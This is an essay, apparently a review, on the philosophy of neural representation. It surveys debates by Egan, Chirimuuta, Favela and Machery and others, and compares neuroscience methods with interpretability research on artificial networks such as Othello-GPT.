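The same approach can suggest hypotheses about a rat's brain. Suppose a rat walks three metres north and then four metres east. It would have reached the same point by walking the four metres east first. If we project the structure of space onto the hippocampus, we should expect both routes to leave the place cells in roughly the same state. Researchers can test this causal hypothesis, and the idea that the cells represent locations makes it easy to think of.

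Realists object that scientists can't take representation for granted. The philosopher Robert Cummins called doing so "a kind of explanatory loan". If nobody can give an account of representation that fits the theories that rely on it, those theories are ill founded in that respect. Richmond replies that scientists need such an account only if their explanations work by attributing a special property, not if they work by providing a useful model.

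A realist could also ask why the structure of space models the hippocampus so well. The obvious answer is that evolution and learning shaped the cells to track space, just as Greek engineers designed the gears to track the moon. Richmond can accept this history without calling the result representation. But not every successful projection has such a history. Electric current behaves in some ways like water in a pipe, yet a wire doesn't represent water. Richmond has explained how talk of representation helps scientists, but the difference between the hippocampus and the wire still seems to be a fact about the systems.

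Chirimuuta (2024), in *Evaluating Neural Representations*, gives another account of how the concept helps. A visual neuron's firing has many causes, including the activity of earlier neurons, chemical processes in the cell and light reaching the eye. Cognitive neuroscientists usually want to explain how brain activity fits an animal's behaviour to its surroundings, so the most relevant cause is often an object some distance away. Calling the firing a representation of that object justifies leaving out the causes in between.

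Chirimuuta compares this to explaining why a warbler migrates on a particular day. Hormonal changes are part of the answer, but they don't explain why warblers migrate at all. That explanation has to mention the food at their destination and leave out most of the anatomical changes through which natural selection worked. In both cases, the more distant cause matters because of the kind of question being asked. Chirimuuta sets aside whether neural representations exist.

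Coelho Mollo, in *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, objects that representational explanation is not mainly a way of simplifying. He argues that explaining how an animal responds to its environment requires describing the relation between its internal states and distant things, and that an account of the steps in between would explain something else. He also argues that if representations appear in so many successful explanations, we should cautiously believe that they exist.

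Chirimuuta agrees about the relation but resists the conclusion. She worries that anyone who commits to neural representations will feel obliged to define them using concepts from supposedly more basic sciences. She would rather let neuroscientists use the concept on their own terms, and would even accept that representation is a basic relation that needs no such definition. Coelho Mollo replies that current theories of content already draw on learning, development and the cognitive sciences themselves.

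Chirimuuta's account works best when the distant object is present. If a face area responds to a house, "it represents a face" doesn't pick out the cause of that response, because there was no face. The phrase must refer to what usually causes such responses, or to what they are for. Chirimuuta recognises that people can represent faces that don't exist, and sees this as a sign that talk of representation leaves out the causal chain. But then something other than the present causes must determine that the content is "face". Theories based on function are attempts to identify it.

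### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan gives content an even smaller role. In a Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan distinguishes a scientific theory from the informal "gloss" that scientists put on it, and places content in the gloss. The theory describes the mathematical function that part of the brain computes, the algorithm and structures involved, and the relevant facts about the animal's normal environment.

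The mathematical description applies in any environment. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan discusses a theory on which the brain guides a reaching hand by subtracting the hand's position from the target's, much as the warehouse robot finds its charger. Another example is a function that finds sharp changes in brightness. Computing it helps animals see only because, in our world, such changes often mark the edges of objects. Egan thinks the mathematical description and this fact about the environment together explain why the animal succeeds, without saying that anything represents an edge.

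Content is still useful for sorting the system's responses into accurate ones and mistakes. But Egan thinks the content we assign depends partly on what we want to explain. When a frog snaps at a fly, its internal state correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. Someone interested in the frog's place in its ecosystem might say the state represents a fly, while someone studying how the frog's eyes guide its tongue might say it represents a small dark moving thing.

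A commenter objected that scientists start with abilities they already describe in terms of content, such as recognising an object. Egan agreed, but replied that an explanation of an ability need not use the same terms as its description.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's two conditions for content to be part of a theory and argues that content sometimes meets them. The first is that scientists identify states partly by their content, so that changing the content would change what the system does or how it does it. The second is that the content depends on a natural relation and not on the scientists' interests. Heemskerk argues that the content in Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition meets both conditions, because what the system can distinguish and decode constrains it.

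A system's ability to distinguish things constrains what scientists can say it represents. If it responds differently to a face and to two dots above a curved line, they can't treat these descriptions as interchangeable. But if this ability alone determined content, the disjunction problem would return. When a frog that can't tell a fly from a small dark pellet snapped at a pellet, the content of its representation would be "fly or pellet", so it would make no mistake.

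Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that Egan can't treat vehicles as real and content as a gloss, because neuroscientists need content to find the vehicles. Neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with something, provisionally treat it as a representation of that thing, and revise both the vehicle and the content. For example, they might stop looking at how often single cells fire and look instead at the timing of the impulses or the pattern across a whole population.

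In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan says that the stimulus an experimenter varies helps to determine content but isn't itself content. The correlation between the stimulus and the activity does belong in the theory. Egan also accepts that a provisional content can help scientists discover a vehicle, but denies that this makes it part of the finished theory. This seems right. A plumber might find a leak by imagining that the water wants to reach the cellar, but that wouldn't be part of the explanation of the leak. However, Egan's reply doesn't settle the question of error. If a state can be false independently of what scientists want to explain, then at least one use of content is more than a gloss.

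### How researchers use the word

If researchers agreed about what "representation" means, that might at least settle what neuroscientists are committed to when they use the word. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery tested whether researchers agree in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), a survey of 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. Participants read about a fictional experiment in which a person's brain responded to pictures of faces. They then rated, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), how far they agreed that the brain activity represented the faces, was about them, identified them, responded to them, processed them or carried information about them.

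The survey contained four studies, each about a different property that representations might need. Favela and Machery, in *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, report these results:

| Question | Comparison | Effect on willingness to speak of representation |
|---|---|---|
| Does scale matter? | One neuron or a whole area | No sign that participants expected either |
| Does specificity matter? | Responds only to faces, or also to houses | It mattered to psychologists, with no evidence that it did to neuroscientists |
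| Does function matter? | Correlation alone, or a role in a wider network | No difference |
| Can the brain be wrong? | The face area responds once to a house | Participants were reluctant to call this misrepresentation |

Participants were more willing to say that the brain responded to faces, processed them or carried information about them than that it represented them. On average, they neither accepted nor rejected the word "represents". Favela and Machery had instead predicted that scientists would treat all six descriptions alike and would be willing to call some brain activity a misrepresentation.

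Favela and Machery conclude from their survey that the concept of representation is unclear and confused. Their results seem to conflict with Pohl and colleagues' view that neuroscientists implicitly agree on what characterises representation. The two aren't strictly incompatible, though, because Pohl and colleagues describe evidence that builds up over many studies, while the survey asked for a quick judgement about a single study. The survey's description of a wider network is also much weaker evidence that neural activity is used than an experiment in which stimulating cells changes behaviour.

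The reluctance to speak of misrepresentation could have a more ordinary explanation. One commenter suggested that scientists want to know a lot about what a part of the brain does before they say it has gone wrong, and Favela and Machery admit that their data can't rule this out. *Commentary on Favela and Machery* considers a more pessimistic interpretation, on which scientists tend to understand content in purely causal terms. If so, many neuroscientists who say that a cell represents a face may mean only what Krakauer and Ramsey mean when they call such a cell a causal mediator.

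Favela and Machery suggest that researchers could make the concept of representation more precise, abandon it or accept its imprecision. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend accepting it, at least for now. They argue that the concept is meant to help explain how nervous systems make abilities such as memory and perception possible. Scientists don't yet know whether those explanations will involve single neurons, patterns across many cells or something else, so a precise definition could exclude the right answer.

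In their example, pressing on your closed eye may make you see spots of light, because neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists still say that these neurons represent light, because only the response to light is relevant to vision. A causal account would list both light and pressure as causes, so deciding which one the neurons represent depends on an idea of what the neurons contribute to.

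A commenter on Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's post asked how scientists would recognise a successful explanation if they don't yet know what form it will take. The commenter also argued that no amount of data about firing rates could settle what something means. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's argument is a good reason not to fix a definition too early, but it doesn't justify switching meanings within an argument.

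### How far the comparison with networks goes

Neuroscience and neural network research are most alike in their methods. Neuroscientists' decoders correspond to probes, brain stimulation to adding a vector to the activations, and lesions to setting units to zero. These methods raise the same problems, such as how complicated a decoder should be. Some neuroscientists count only information that a linear decoder can extract, since a single neuron could easily decode it. Pohl and colleagues are sceptical of deciding this in advance, because brains can use complicated codes too. Researchers who study causal abstraction face the same choice about which mappings to allow.

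In both brains and networks, the clearest patterns may also appear only across many units, as they did in the monkeys that judged either movement or colour. The conference abstract *Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations* argues that these patterns make a real causal difference. They can stay the same when individual neurons change, and researchers can intervene on them.

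This is a good argument for treating population patterns as causes. The abstract also argues that the patterns are genuine representations, because changing their content changes the output. But an experimenter changes the content by changing the pattern, so the result doesn't show which of the two changed the output. To separate them, we would need to change the content while keeping the pattern the same, as with the two identical weight files, and then the output wouldn't change.

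The comparison is weaker when it comes to history. To apply a theory that bases content on evolution, we have to reconstruct what happened in the distant past. For a network, engineers can keep the training data and save the weights at every stage. They can also retrain it on different data to see which states still develop, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of the hippocampus. So we can answer many more questions about how a network's states arose. But it is less clear that training gives these states functions that concern the world, especially if it rewards only predicting text.

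Animals and language models also differ in their contact with the world. A rat's place cells respond as it moves, and its movements affect what it encounters next. Chirimuuta's approach relies on such a connection, since neuroscientists who follow it look for the distant object that matters to the animal's behaviour. For a language model that receives the word "rain", the distant cause could be someone typing, what that person believes or the weather outside. We can't always tell from the model's task which of these to choose. A network that controls a robot is more like the rat in this respect.

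### What complete access changes

The largest difference between studying brains and studying artificial networks is how much researchers can observe and control. Neuroscientists can rarely rule out that cells they didn't record are responsible for an effect. In an artificial network, researchers can record every activation, repeat a run exactly and change one number at a time. If representation were only a substitute for missing data, these researchers should need it much less than neuroscientists do.

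Mace and Roskies allow that a complete theory of some part of the brain might be purely computational and causal, with no mention of content. A trained network comes much closer than a brain to providing the data for such a theory. Yet researchers who study networks constantly talk about representations, which is only weak evidence that they need to. Inman Harvey, commenting on Favela and Machery's survey, suggests that people in AI take representations for granted, "as a fish takes water for granted", because computer programming is built around them. The survey did not include a group of AI researchers, so it can't test this suggestion.

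Othello-GPT provides better evidence. Researchers had complete access to its activations from the start, but they found the simple structure of its board state only when they looked for "mine" instead of "black". They needed a better hypothesis about what the activations might be tracking, which further measurement would not have supplied. Similarly, in a study of a games-console chip, complete data about the transistors didn't reveal how the chip was organised.

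Complete access to a network also doesn't give researchers complete access to the features its states might track. Someone who has recorded every activation can still mistake a response to colour for a response to ripeness if they never test the network on ripe green apples. In principle, they could test it on any picture, but they have to decide which pictures are worth trying.

Egan could accept all of this and say that content helps researchers discover causal structure but is not part of the finished theory. This is plausible for Othello-GPT's legal moves, since a function of 64 variables would make the same predictions. But suppose a language model says that two medicines are safe to take together. A complete record of its activations might show which internal state led to this answer, and what would have happened if that state had been different. To find out whether the state was false,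 someone would still have to know what it represented and what happens when people take the two medicines together.
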